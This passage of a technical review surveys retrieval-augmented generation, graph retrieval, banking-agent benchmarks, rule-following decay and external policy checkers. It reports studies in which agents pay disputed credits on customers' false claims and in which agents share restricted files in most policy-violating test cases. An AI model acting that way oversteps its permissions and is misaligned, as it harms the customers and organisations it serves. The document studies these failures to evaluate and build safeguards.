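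The researchers tested S-RAG with a schema written by a model and with one they had prepared themselves. The table gives the share of answers that a judge model marked correct on three sets of aggregative questions.

| System | Hotels | World Cups | Company filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 33% | 68% | 60% |
| As many documents as fit in the prompt | 47% | 44% | 4% |
| S-RAG, schema written by a model | 52% | 77% | 23% |
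| S-RAG, schema prepared by the researchers | 90% | 86% | 73% |

The hotel pages are the best test because the researchers generated them, so the answers could not have been in any model's training data. The World Cup questions are less informative because OpenAI's o3 answered 71% of them correctly without documents, slightly better than ordinary RAG did with documents.

Ordinary RAG easily beat the automatic schema on long, complex company filings. The prepared schema did better than both, but it contained every field the test questions needed, so its scores are close to a best case. Preparing it took only a few hours, which an organisation could easily justify for questions it asks often.

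A complete answer also requires a decision about which documents it must cover. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026), a benchmark of questions that ask for every entity meeting certain conditions, therefore defines the correct answers relative to a fixed collection. An exact count of the Paris hotels in a database can still be wrong for the city if the database is missing some.

### Chains of facts

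Ordinary retrieval also has trouble with questions that link several facts. *ScalableRAG* (Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which county contains Erik Hort's birthplace. The article about Hort gives his birthplace as Montebello, New York, and the article about Montebello places it in Rockland County. The question does not mention Montebello, so a similarity search is unlikely to return the second article.

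In a knowledge graph, the two facts form a path from Erik Hort to his birthplace, Montebello, and from there to Rockland County. A program can find Hort and follow the links. In their survey of systems that combine graphs with language models, Liu and colleagues distinguish between retrieving such a path as evidence and running a query on the graph. If the question is which organisations operate facilities in a researcher's birthplace, a retrieved path might lead to one organisation, while a query can find the city, go through all its facilities in the graph and return every operator. The query computes the answer outside the model, whereas constrained decoding over a graph limits what the model can write.

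Many collections have no graph, so a model has to build one by extracting entities and relations from the text. Microsoft's GraphRAG then groups related entities into communities and has a model summarise each one. Its local search starts from the entities that match the question, while its global search uses high-level summaries. Another system, HippoRAG2, uses a graph to find relevant passages but gives the model the original text.

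*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using the same passage length and the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the answers. The first two columns of the table give F1 scores, and the last two give accuracy.

| Method | Single facts | Chains of facts | Questions about time | Questions with no answer in the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 64.8% | 60.0% | 30.7% | 96.0% |
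| HippoRAG2 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 49.9% | 85.7% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 63.0% | 61.7% | 50.6% | 80.1% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 54.5% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
| Extracted relations only | 34.3% | 25.0% | 18.7% | 98.7% |

Ordinary RAG was best on questions about single facts. HippoRAG2 and GraphRAG's local search did better on questions that required linking several facts, but only by two or three points. Their advantage was much larger on questions about time, which drew on several news articles. Ordinary RAG was much better than either at identifying questions the documents couldn't answer. GraphRAG's global search usually failed to identify them, probably because a broad summary contains something related to almost any question.

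Extracted relations without the original text did badly because extraction loses information. Only about 65% of the entities in correct answers were in the graph, so even an exhaustive search of it would miss about a third of them. A better extraction model helps. With a larger model writing the answers, GraphRAG's accuracy on the news questions rose from 71% to 75% when GPT-4o built the graph instead of GPT-4o mini, compared with 66% for ordinary RAG.

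Each method also answered some questions that the other missed. Of the news questions, 13.6% were answered correctly only with GraphRAG's local search and 11.6% only with ordinary RAG. Giving the larger model the results of both searches improved on the better method by 6.4%, but required running both searches.

*UnWeaving the knots of GraphRAG* (Tuora, Galiński and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by researchers at Samsung, was less favourable to graphs. Ordinary RAG gave more factually correct answers than GraphRAG on all four datasets, while HippoRAG2 beat ordinary RAG on two and lost on the other two. On MuSiQue, which tests chained questions, HippoRAG2 scored 0.220 and ordinary RAG 0.201. GraphRAG scored 0.135, below the 0.148 that the model achieved with no documents. Three of the four datasets contained mostly questions about single facts, and the researchers note that these datasets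 were built in a way that resembles ordinary RAG, which may have given it an advantage.

GraphRAG's designers intended it mainly for broad questions about a whole collection, such as its main themes. Here too, the benefit may not come from the graph. Liu and colleagues report that GraphRAG's community summaries produced more comprehensive and diverse answers than ordinary retrieval, but so did summaries made without a graph. The two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in an analysis of the individual claims in the answers.

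### Databases, graphs and agents compared

Hasson and colleagues ran all these approaches with the same model, GPT-4.1. They also tested A-RAG, an agent that can search repeatedly, and their own system, ScalableRAG. The figures are scores from a judge model, which could give partial credit.

| System | Hotels (counts, lists and averages) | MuSiQue (chains of facts) | FinanceBench (company filings) |
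|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 14.0 | 38.5 | 32.1 |
| A-RAG, repeated search | 22.0 | 57.0 | 77.4 |
| HippoRAG2 | 19.7 | 50.4 | 61.1 |
| GraphRAG | 1.0 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| S-RAG with an automatic schema | 46.6 | 3.3 | 18.3 |
| ScalableRAG | 56.0 | 58.1 | 76.3 |

The S-RAG database was more than three times as good as ordinary RAG on the hotel questions, but almost useless for chains of facts. Hotel pages all describe the same kind of thing, so a table with one row per page can hold most of what people ask about. MuSiQue's documents cover people, places and events, which have few fields in common. Koshorek and colleagues acknowledge that their method only suits collections that fit a single schema. They also offer a hybrid version, which uses the database to select documents and then applies ordinary RAG to them. Even with a prepared schema, it scored only 70% on the full set of company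 filing questions, compared with 68% for ordinary RAG.

Repeated search handled chains well without a graph, because the agent could read the article about Erik Hort and then search for Montebello. It was still poor at counting, because the agent can't reliably tell whether it has found every matching hotel and has to keep track of the earlier ones in its prompt.

ScalableRAG gives an agent a place outside the prompt to store complete sets of documents. The agent writes a text pattern, and a program checks it against every document and saves the matches as a named set. The agent can then combine sets, extract a number from each document and have the program compute a count or an average. Removing this storage but keeping the pattern search lowered the score on a smaller set of 50 hotels from 71.7 to 38.4.

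These operations are exact only for the pattern the agent chose. A search for "swimming pool" would miss a page that mentions only a "heated indoor pool", and the program would then correctly count an incomplete set of pages. ScalableRAG does warn the agent about possible omissions, for example when many excluded documents contain an important word from the question. But its score of 56 on the hotels shows that even the best of these systems often fails to give a complete answer. The researchers work for Cohesity, which develops ScalableRAG, and their version of ordinary RAG used a small embedding model, which may have made it look worse than a well-built system would.

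### What the structure costs

To build a graph, a model must process the entire collection before anyone asks a question. In tests by Han and colleagues on a collection of news articles, ordinary RAG took 135 seconds to build its index, GraphRAG took 5,560, and a simpler graph of extracted relations took 7,702. Retrieval was then slightly faster with GraphRAG than with ordinary RAG, but took about eight times as long with the simpler graph.

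On MuSiQue, Tuora and colleagues found that GraphRAG's language model processed and wrote about 68 million tokens to build the index, and HippoRAG2's about 5 million. Ordinary RAG needed only an embedding model for this step, which processed 285,000 tokens. The graph methods also used longer prompts, which averaged about 7,800 tokens per question for GraphRAG and 4,300 for HippoRAG2, compared with about 770 for ordinary RAG.

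Some graphs require less computation than this. In *GraphRAG-Bench* (2025), GraphRAG took 1,797 seconds to index the material and about 45 seconds per retrieval, while another graph method, GFM-RAG, took 94 seconds to index it and 2 seconds per retrieval. *When Is Graph Structure Worth Its Cost?* (2026) introduces a graph system that reduces computation further by limiting how much it extracts. But it concludes that retrieval without a graph may be more practical on a tight budget, even though it produced worse answers in the paper's tests.

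ScalableRAG avoids most of this preparation by creating sets only when a question needs them. For collections too large to scan each time, a second version first builds a simple word index. It indexed five million documents in under 20 minutes, while A-RAG's index was still unfinished after 48 hours. The second version scored 81.5 on 100 questions about linked facts, but the test had no counting questions, so it is unclear how well the system would count across millions of documents.

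An organisation should therefore check what its users ask before building anything. If most questions concern single facts, a graph adds cost and may make the answers slightly worse. If users occasionally ask questions that require connecting several facts, an agent that searches repeatedly is probably enough. A database is worth the effort when the documents share a structure and people regularly need totals or complete lists.

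The bank in the refund case already has such a database, and a query on the account records can count the customer's waivers over the last 12 months. If the model writes this query, it might count from 1 January instead. A developer can avoid this by writing the query in advance and having the software fill in the date and the customer's account number.

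## Rules given to the model as text: finding a rule and applying it

After a query counts the customer's recent waivers, the refund assistant still has to compare the count with the right limit in the bank's written policies. Suppose the page on late fees gives only the general rule of one waiver in any 12 months, and a separate document, the terms for premium accounts, allows a second. The assistant then has to do five things.

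1. Find the rule. The late-fee page closely matches the customer's request, so the retriever returns it.
2. Find the exceptions. The premium terms are mostly about interest rates and travel insurance, so they rank low in a search about late fees.
3. Establish the facts. The bank's records show a premium account and one waiver eight months ago.
4. Apply the rule. One earlier waiver is below the limit of two, so the refund is due.
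5. Act on the result. The assistant sends a refund call for $35 and a reply that includes the required notice.

The assistant may not be able to follow this order, because it has little reason to search the premium terms for the exception until it knows that the customer has a premium account. A system that searches only once, using the customer's message, will probably miss the exception. Even after a perfect search, the assistant still has to complete the last three steps.

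### A test with a simulated bank

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, tested AI agents on very similar work. The test uses a fictional bank with 698 policy and product documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, and 97 customer service tasks. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and the recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead.

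An average task requires 9.5 tool calls, which are requests to look up or change records, and information from 18.6 documents. The agent has 14 tools from the start. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so the agent must find the right document before it can use one of them.

A run counts as a success only if the bank's database ends in the correct state. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each task could be completed using its gold documents, the smallest set of documents that contains everything the task requires. A language model played the customer. In four of 194 sampled conversations, it made mistakes that could have prevented success.

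The table shows pass^1, the average success rate in a single attempt. In the last column, the agent used typed commands to search the documents as files.

| Model | Gold documents supplied | Embedding search | Keyword search (BM25) | File search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.7% | 19.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 20.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 33.8% | 17.8% | 16.8% | 22.4% |
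| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.2% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 32.7% | 24.7% | 24.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 15.7% | 12.4% | 9.5% | 11.6% |

The best result with search was 25.5%, by GPT-5.2 with file search. Supplying the gold documents removes the first two of the five steps, since the agent no longer has to find rules or exceptions. The best result was then 39.7%, by Claude 4.5 Opus, which still failed in 60.3% of runs with every necessary document in its prompt. It failed in 75.3% of runs with file search, so perfect retrieval would have prevented only about a fifth of those failures.

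Even that probably overstates what a better retriever could achieve. The gold documents leave out everything irrelevant, so they also show the model which rules matter. When Shi and colleagues put all 698 documents in the prompt, the model had every document it needed, but the best success rate was only about 12%. An organisation with a similar collection would do better to search it than to put it all in the prompt.

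Agents still need the documents, and without access to them completed only about 2% of tasks. The queries an agent writes also affect how many documents it finds. With the same embedding search, Claude 4.5 Opus found 57% of the gold documents and GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28%.

Rare mistakes add up over an average of 9.5 calls, so a model can score this low even if it gets most individual steps right. The strict scoring is reasonable for a bank, since a customer whose card is cancelled but never replaced still has a problem.

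Shi and colleagues measured pass^4, the probability that an agent completes a task in all four independent attempts. The best result with search was 13.4%. With the gold documents, Claude 4.5 Opus reached 26.8%, or 26 of the 97 tasks. If it had the same 39.7% chance on every task, pass^4 would be about 2.5%. Its successes were therefore concentrated in tasks that it completed every time. A bank could use repeated tests to identify such tasks and leave the others to its staff.

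### What the agents got wrong

Shi and colleagues classified the failures by having language models explain each failed run and then grouping the explanations. The percentages are rough, and the four types below account for a little under half of the failures.

About 23% involved inefficient searches or unjustified assumptions. When one customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards, although the bank also had referral programmes for other accounts.

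In about 14.5%, the agent mishandled products or policies that affect one another. One task was to find the highest interest rate on savings. Some documents advertised a bonus rate for customers who also took out a particular credit card. Many agents recommended that combination, although another savings account had a higher rate even without a bonus.

In about 5%, the agent did things in the wrong order. One customer wanted to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending. An agent that followed the order of the customer's requests opened the dispute first, so the bank rejected the increase.

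In about 4%, the agent trusted the customer over the records. In one case, the system reported that a dispute was still under review. The customer then claimed the bank had approved it, and many agents paid the credit without checking. In the refund case, a customer could similarly make a false claim to have a premium account, and a better search of the policy documents would not expose it.

Newer models do much better. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the same set of banking tasks, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score has doubled since the original paper and is well above the 39.7% that Claude 4.5 Opus achieved with the gold documents. The test conditions may differ, but such a large gain suggests that newer models are better at applying the policies as well as finding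 them. The leading model still fails nearly half the time, so a bank could not yet leave this range of work to it unsupervised.

### When all the rules are in the prompt

An older test, *RULEARENA* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), measured how well models apply rules in a task with no search or conversation. It has 816 problems based on 95 real rules on airline baggage fees, US income tax and National Basketball Association (NBA) player transactions. Each prompt contained a problem and the rules for its field. The table gives the share of final answers that were right on the easiest and hardest problems.

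| Model | Baggage fees, easiest | Baggage fees, hardest | Income tax, easiest | Income tax, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 1% | 32% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 54% | 21% | 72% | 19% |

The models usually got most of the work right. On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o used 91% of the relevant rules and correctly applied about 95% of those it used, but got none of the 100 final answers right. Each problem required many rules, and one mistake was usually enough to make the total wrong.

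The models most often overlooked rules that apply only under certain conditions, such as charges for overweight bags. The exception for premium accounts is a rule of this kind. The models also confused similar rules. NBA teams below the salary cap must use a different exception from teams above it, and a model sometimes picked the wrong one.

Rules that combine several earlier results were particularly hard to apply. In one example, a bag was both overweight (a $200 fee) and oversize (a $30 fee). The airline charges only the higher fee, but the model added them to get $230. In another example, the model chose the right tax rate but calculated 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much.

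Letting the models write and run Python code improved their results substantially, but many answers were still wrong. Code corrects the arithmetic, but a program that adds the two baggage fees still overcharges the passenger, even though its sum is correct. Adding irrelevant rules to the prompt made the results worse, which is consistent with the poor results in the simulated bank when the prompt contained every document.

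A worked example in the prompt also helped with the baggage-fee problems, raising o1-preview's score on the hardest ones from 21% to 46%. But on the harder NBA problems, models given an example generally got fewer answers right, even though they used more of the relevant rules.

These models are now far out of date. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests a similar skill by having models calculate taxes and benefits for 100 US households. In its results of 30 September 2026, the best of 46 models, GPT-6 Sol, exactly matched the reference amounts 95.0% of the time. A much cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, reached 92.1% at $0.002 per household. The two tests use different problems, so their scores are not directly comparable, but current models are clearly much better at this kind of calculation.

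The gap between 95% on PolicyBench and 51% on the banking tasks suggests that the main difficulty is no longer calculation. In the banking tasks, the agent has to work out which rules matter during a conversation with a customer, then change the records correctly. A current model would probably compare one waiver with a limit of two correctly. It is more likely to miss the premium terms or rely on what the customer says about the account.

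### Prohibitions in long conversations

A model may also follow a rule early in a conversation and break it later. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with simulated conversations about a computer fault. In the second turn (a turn is one message and the model's reply), the model read a file with three requirements and five prohibitions. After a varying number of further turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the fault, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

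In the study's best-known result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a prohibition on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with a requirement stayed at 100%. These figures cover only one model and one prohibition. The table gives Mistral Large 3's results for all eight rules, based on 30 conversations of each length.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
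| Never use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Never use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Never use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Never use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Compliance declined sharply only for the prohibitions on bullet points and code blocks, which are both common in technical reports. The model was unlikely to use the word "however" anyway, so that rule was easier to follow. The results therefore suggest that prohibitions weaken with time only when they conflict with what the model would normally write.

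The pattern also varied between models. Gamage tested 12 but recorded per-rule results for only four. Compliance with the bullet point rule fell from 60% to 10% in Qwen 3.5, moved up and down in Nemotron 120B, and stayed at 100% in Gemma 4 31B. Models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 included the audit tag in only 47% of its reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 25.

Gamage attributes the decline mainly to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text. As the conversation grows, the model has to weigh the file with the rules against more and more other text. Another explanation is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. A reply that contains the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points doesn't remind it to avoid them. Once the model has used bullet points, that reply becomes an example of breaking the rule.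 The experiment can't fully separate these explanations.

The study was partly about security rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords, but it tested only formatting rules. Gamage argues that both kinds of rule require the model to suppress something it would otherwise write, but acknowledges that nobody has measured whether compliance with both declines at the same rate. Models receive training against some harmful outputs, which could make those prohibitions more durable than a ban on bullet points.

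*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found that compliance with users' instructions declines more generally over long conversations. It simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with 11 models, mostly open ones, using real users' instructions about form and style. When the user gave one instruction at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. With three, it fell by 38%.

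The fall was 63% when the user began with one instruction and added two more later. Part of this fall occurred because a reply counted as correct only if it followed every current instruction, so later replies had more conditions to meet. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, declined less but still ended below 60% in the tests with three instructions.

When the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its original level and then fell again. Models therefore follow a recent instruction better than an old one, which supports Gamage's recommendation to repeat important prohibitions every few turns. Similarly, a developer could have the refund assistant's prompt repeat the waiver policy just before the model decides on the refund. Retrieving the policy only at the start is riskier, especially if later searches add many documents to the conversation.

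### Checking documents against regulations

Some organisations use RAG to check whether a document complies with a regulation. The model has to find the relevant requirement and then judge whether the document meets it. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, a master's thesis by Mariyanayagam (2026), measured these steps separately for 93 information security risks.

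For each risk, the model had to identify the relevant clause in two documents. One was ISO/IEC 27002, a widely used international standard. The other was guidance on NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, published in June 2025 by the EU agency ENISA. The model then judged whether the organisation's security measures covered the clause fully, partly or not at all. With RAG, it chose from the five clauses the retriever ranked highest.

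| | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with RAG | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ISO clause in the top five | – | 95.7% | – | 95.7% |
| Right ISO clause chosen | 43.0% | 79.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| Right ENISA clause in the top five | – | 63.4% | – | 63.4% |
| Right ENISA clause chosen | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 35.5% |
| Coverage judged correctly | 59.1% | 65.6% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

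As with factual questions, RAG helped most when the model had not already learned the document's content. Claude Opus 4.6 did well enough on the ISO standard without retrieval that adding it made no significant difference, but neither model could identify a single ENISA clause without it. Even when the retriever found the right ENISA clause, the models chose it only a little over half the time.

Retrieval had much less effect on the judgment about coverage. Mariyanayagam also reports a more lenient measure, which accepts an answer one level away from the right one. On this measure, GPT-5.1 improved from 78.5% to 98.9% with RAG. But "partly covered" is next to both other levels, so a program that always gave that answer would score 100%, which makes the stricter figures in the table more informative.

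With RAG, GPT-5.1 never classified a clause as fully covered, although the organisation's measures were complete in a third of the cases. It classified nearly all the others correctly. Mariyanayagam argues that reporting a gap that does not exist is a relatively safe error, because missing a real one can do more harm. That is true if an expert reviews every report. But because the tool never passes a complete document, the expert cannot use it to decide which documents to skip, so it saves less work than its accuracy suggests.

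Drug regulation provides a smaller example. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information*, Waikar, Bhat and Ramanathan (2026) used a RAG system to compare the labels of five approved drugs with guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The system correctly listed the drugs' approved uses and warnings. Two of the researchers checked its claims about missing or inconsistent content in two of the labels, and the results were mixed, with some errors.

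In its assessments of three drug labels, the system mentioned the need for parents' consent and children's agreement, which are requirements for clinical trials, not for labels. These statements had a real source, because the researchers had included guidance on trials in the document collection.

The researchers also had a RAG system review the statistical plan for a tuberculosis drug trial. Its comments did not conflict with the FDA guidance, and an automated measure rated them 100% faithful to the supplied documents. They scored only 65.9% on a separate measure of clinical pharmacology quality, mainly because the review left out important details. GPT-4o without the guidance identified a weakness in how the plan handled several secondary outcomes, which the RAG system missed, but the RAG system gave more detailed suggestions for improvement. A single trial can't establish which approach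 is generally better, but this one shows that a review can be fully grounded in its sources and still miss a serious problem.

### When the policy is ambiguous

Tests of rule-following usually assume that each case has one right answer. If the policy is ambiguous, a test can count a reasonable decision as an error. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined how often this happens in the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, an earlier benchmark from the same family as the banking test.

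One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, while another lets passengers with any ticket upgrade their cabin. The policy does not specify whether a passenger can upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents allow this and others refuse, but the benchmark accepts only one answer. Similarly, a bank's waiver policy might not specify whether refunding an earlier fee because of the bank's own mistake counts towards the limit.

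Cao found that such ambiguities affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Without those tasks, GPT-5's success rate rises from 60.0% to 64.5%. The success rates of the other two models, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3, rise by less than one percentage point. Ambiguity can therefore distort a comparison between models, but it explains only a small part of their failures.

GPT-5 failed 19 of its 28 attempts at the seven tasks. Even if all 19 were reasonable decisions and counted as successes, its success rate over all 50 tasks would be only 69.5%. Cao notes that other ambiguities in the policy could affect future tasks, so seven is a minimum count. There is no equivalent estimate for the banking tasks, but given the two reviewers' checks, ambiguity is unlikely to explain most of the 60% failure rate with gold documents.

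Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, has since corrected wrong answers and ambiguities in the older tasks, as it explains in *τ³-Bench*. According to Cao, the revision changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, but left the policy unchanged. Two revised tasks now require opposite answers on whether a ticket can be upgraded in order to change the flight, and adding one sentence to the policy would have settled both.

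Some problems may remain after the revision. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had two language models rate from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour in each revised airline task matched the policy. The average ratings were 5.28 and 3.80. These low ratings are weak evidence of errors, because the benchmark often specifies only the final outcome and the models deducted points for missing steps.

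Cao found two ambiguities in the retail policy but found no task that they affected. The retail tools check many of the rules. For example, the policy allows an agent to modify an order only once, without specifying whether a failed attempt counts. After a successful change, the order gets a new status, and the tool rejects further changes. The airline tools leave more of these decisions to the agent, and the airline policy includes a warning that the software does not check whether a passenger qualifies for a cancellation or compensation.

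The retail policy is also simpler, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the tools. But a developer who builds a rule into a tool has to decide what the rule means in unclear cases, and the tool then applies that decision to every customer's request.

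## Checking rules outside the model: rule engines, solvers and policy graphs

An external checker runs after the model proposes an action, such as a refund. It collects the facts the policy depends on, tests them against formal rules, and allows the action, blocks it or returns it for clarification. Unlike constrained decoding, it checks the complete proposal, and it can use records that are not in the prompt.

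*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a compiler that, before deployment, turns policy documents into guard code for each tool. The guard code then runs before every action. Other systems use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Winston, Winston and Just (2026) describe one such system in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*.

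The checker also needs reliable facts. For *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built a checker that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own statements. A bank should not take account data from customers' messages, because customers' claims can be false too, as some were in the simulated bank.

Checking a written answer is harder than checking an action, because a model first has to extract the claims from the text and may extract them wrongly. According to *VERAFI* (2025), the automated reasoning checks in Amazon's Bedrock service use a model to convert a policy into rules, each written in both formal and ordinary language. The ordinary-language versions should make the rules easier for non-programmers to review.

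### The late-fee rule as a program

The bank's waiver rule takes three lines:

- w = the number of late fees the bank has waived for this customer in the last 12 months
- L = 2 if the account is premium, otherwise 1
- Allow the refund if w < L and the amount equals the late fee.

The records show a premium account, one earlier waiver and a $35 fee. So w is 1, L is 2, and the checker allows a refund of $35 but would block one of $350.

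If the account type is missing from the records, the program cannot calculate the limit L. A customer with no earlier waivers would still qualify, because zero is below both possible limits. For a customer with one earlier waiver, the result depends on the account type, so the checker should return the request for clarification.

Suppose the model that translated the policy received the late-fee page but not the premium terms. The second line then becomes L = 1 for everyone.

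| Account | Earlier waivers | Bank's policy | Checker without the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | Refund | Allow |
| Standard | 1 | Refuse | Block |
| Premium | 0 | Refund | Allow |
| Premium | 1 | Refund | **Block** |
| Premium | 2 | Refuse | Block |

The checker now blocks the refund for the customer in the example and for every other premium customer with one earlier waiver. A model that read both documents and applied the exception correctly 90% of the time would make far fewer mistakes with these customers. But the checker's mistake is easier to repair because it is the same every time. Once somebody notices it, the bank can correct one line and search its logs for everyone affected.

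Only one of the five rows exposes the error, so a set of tests can easily miss it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a translator may omit a clause, and recommends checking that every relevant requirement in the policy has at least one formal rule. That check would find the missing exception only if it included the premium terms, because the faulty program looks complete when compared with the late-fee page alone.

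*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) offers a way to use a translation that is only partly right. It distinguishes sufficient conditions from necessary ones. "No earlier waivers" is sufficient for a refund, so a checker that enforces it never allows a refund that the policy forbids. "Fewer than two earlier waivers" is necessary, so the bank can safely refuse anyone who doesn't meet it. A bank unsure about the exception could allow refunds for customers with no earlier waivers, refuse those with two or more, and send those with exactly one to an employee.

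### When the model cannot see the decisive facts

Some rules depend on records that the model never sees. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a test of this problem called PhantomPolicy. In one case, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and human resources staff may see. The tools return nothing that reveals this restriction.

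Sixty of the 120 cases contain a hidden problem of this kind, and the other 60 are similar requests that the policy permits. Wu and Gong ran all the cases on five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and human reviewers examined the 600 resulting records. Each model carried out 54 to 59 of the 60 violating actions.

These high rates largely result from the study's design. The models lacked the facts they needed, and their instructions were to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. A second run is more informative. Its prompt included the company's general rules but still omitted the restrictions on particular files and people. Violations fell from 95.3% to 40.7% of the risky cases, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 still committed 15 violations and GPT-5.4 nano 51. The models probably became more cautious about anything that looked sensitive. The study counted only violations, so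 it does not show how many legitimate requests they refused.

Wu and Gong then tested an external checker called Sentinel. It uses a knowledge graph of 30 contacts, 40 documents and several projects and groups, with labels that record who may see what. In one case, the assistant reads an overview meant for partners and a confidential financial report, then tries to email a summary of both to Tom Lee, who works for another company. Sentinel handles the email in five steps.

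1. **Translate.** It turns the email into proposed changes to the graph: a "data flows to" link from each document the assistant has read to Tom Lee.
2. **Fork.** It makes a temporary copy of the graph.
3. **Mutate.** It adds the two links to the copy.
4. **Check.** It tests the copy against seven rules. Partners may see the overview, but the report is internal and Tom Lee is external, so the second link breaks a rule.
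5. **Decide.** This is a hard rule, so Sentinel blocks the email. If the email had broken only a soft rule, or if information had been missing, Sentinel would have asked for clarification.

Reading either document was allowed. Sentinel catches the problem because it keeps a list of everything the assistant has read during the session.

Sentinel classified 93.0% of the records correctly, compared with 68.8% for a content filter that looked for dollar amounts and words such as "salary". Allowing every action would have scored about 49%. The filter rarely blocked a legitimate action, but it caught only 40% of the violations, while Sentinel caught 88%. Sentinel missed 37 violations and raised five false alarms. In ten of the misses it returned a request for clarification, so a person might still have stopped the action.

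The comparison favours Sentinel because Wu and Gong created the cases, the graph and the rules. The graph contained every fact needed to detect the violations, and the rules covered all eight types of violation in the test. Wu and Gong deliberately kept the content filter simple and do not present it as equal to commercial products. They did not report a test in which a model received both the rules and the hidden facts. The study therefore shows that access to the right records matters a great deal, but not how much better a program uses those records than a model would.

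A real company's records are rarely so complete. In a separate analysis, Sentinel caught every violation with the full graph. When Wu and Gong removed a random 10% of the entries, it caught 87% on average, and with half of them missing it caught 52%. Removing only the labels that separate internal from external material reduced the detection rate to 40%. Sentinel raised no false alarms at any level, so gaps in the data made it too permissive. For payments, a checker that is too strict is safer. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) blocks the action by default if the policy engine fails.

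### Solvers and tax law

Programs that apply legal rules are much older than language models. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) traces the approach to work such as a 1986 encoding of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. Encoding a law by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers now ask whether a language model can do some or all of it.

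Much of this research uses SARA, a set of 376 invented cases about nine sections of the US tax code. Experts translated the statutes and cases into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program solves every case. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested three methods on the 100 cases where the task is to calculate the tax owed. The first two methods put all the statutes in the prompt, as a perfect retriever would.

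- **Direct:** the model calculates the tax itself.
- **Full translation:** the model translates the relevant statutes and the case into Prolog, which calculates the tax.
- **Case translation:** the model translates only the case, and Prolog applies the hand-coded statutes. The prompt includes five similar cases with their correct translations.

The table gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer.

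| Model | Direct | Full translation | Case translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Full translation gave fewer right answers than direct calculation for every model except o3. It also gave fewer wrong answers, because many faulty programs failed to run and the system then gave no answer.

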